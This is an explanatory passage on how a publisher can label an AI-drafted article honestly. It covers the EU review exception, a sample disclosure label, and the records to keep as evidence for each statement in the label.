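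Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In experiments on creative writing, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans found that people rated a text lower when they learned that AI had produced it. The drop may be smaller for practical advice, where readers care less about the writer's imagination, but a publisher that labels its AI-written articles can still lose readers to one that doesn't.

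Under the EU's exception, a publisher can avoid the label by reviewing the article. A proper review benefits readers more than an "AI-generated" notice on an article nobody has checked, but a publisher could also glance at the article and call that a review. Readers can't tell the difference, so the exception depends on records that an authority can inspect.

### A sample label and record

Suppose the magazine's editor checks the facts in the flood article, searches every sentence, removes Match B and credits Match C. The EU exception would probably apply, but the magazine chooses to tell readers anyway:

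> A chatbot with web search drafted this article. [Editor's name] checked the facts and searched the text for copied passages before publication. The advice on shutting off gas, electricity and water comes from [title and link], which we reuse under [name and link of licence]. If you find an error or recognize a passage from elsewhere, you can write to [address].

The label mentions a search but doesn't claim that the article is free of copied text. No search can establish that, so "plagiarism-free" and "100% original" would be overstatements. "AI-assisted" understates the chatbot's role if it wrote the whole first draft. If the editor had searched only the five most distinctive sentences, the label would have to read "searched selected passages". If nobody had searched, the label should not have mentioned copying.

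Reuse terms belong in a separate notice: "You may republish our own text with credit. This permission does not cover quotations or the government advice, which has its own licence." The magazine should include "our own" only if it can reliably show other websites which passages are its own.

The magazine then needs evidence for each statement:

| Statement | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| A chatbot drafted the article | The unedited answer, the prompt, the date, and the model's name and version |
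| The editor checked the facts | The editor's name, the date, the sources consulted and the corrections made |
| The editor searched for copied passages | The version searched, the tools and phrases used, and the decision on each match |
| The advice comes from the government page | A saved copy of the page, the licence and the required credit |
| Nobody used AI after the final review | The approved version, the published version and a list of the differences |

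The finished article can't replace records of how it was written. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026) imagines two researchers who end up with identical wording. One accepted a model's argument without question, while the other developed and tested the argument in a long exchange with the model. No analysis of the wording could tell the two apart. Las Vergnas suggests keeping conversations, successive versions and records of sources, but warns that even these don't prove that a person had real control. The editor's corrections are therefore better evidence of a review than a signed form.

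The magazine also has to update the record when the article changes. If it asks a chatbot to revise the flood advice next spring, the editor's old review and search won't cover the new sentences. Someone must do both for those sentences before the same label can stay at the top.
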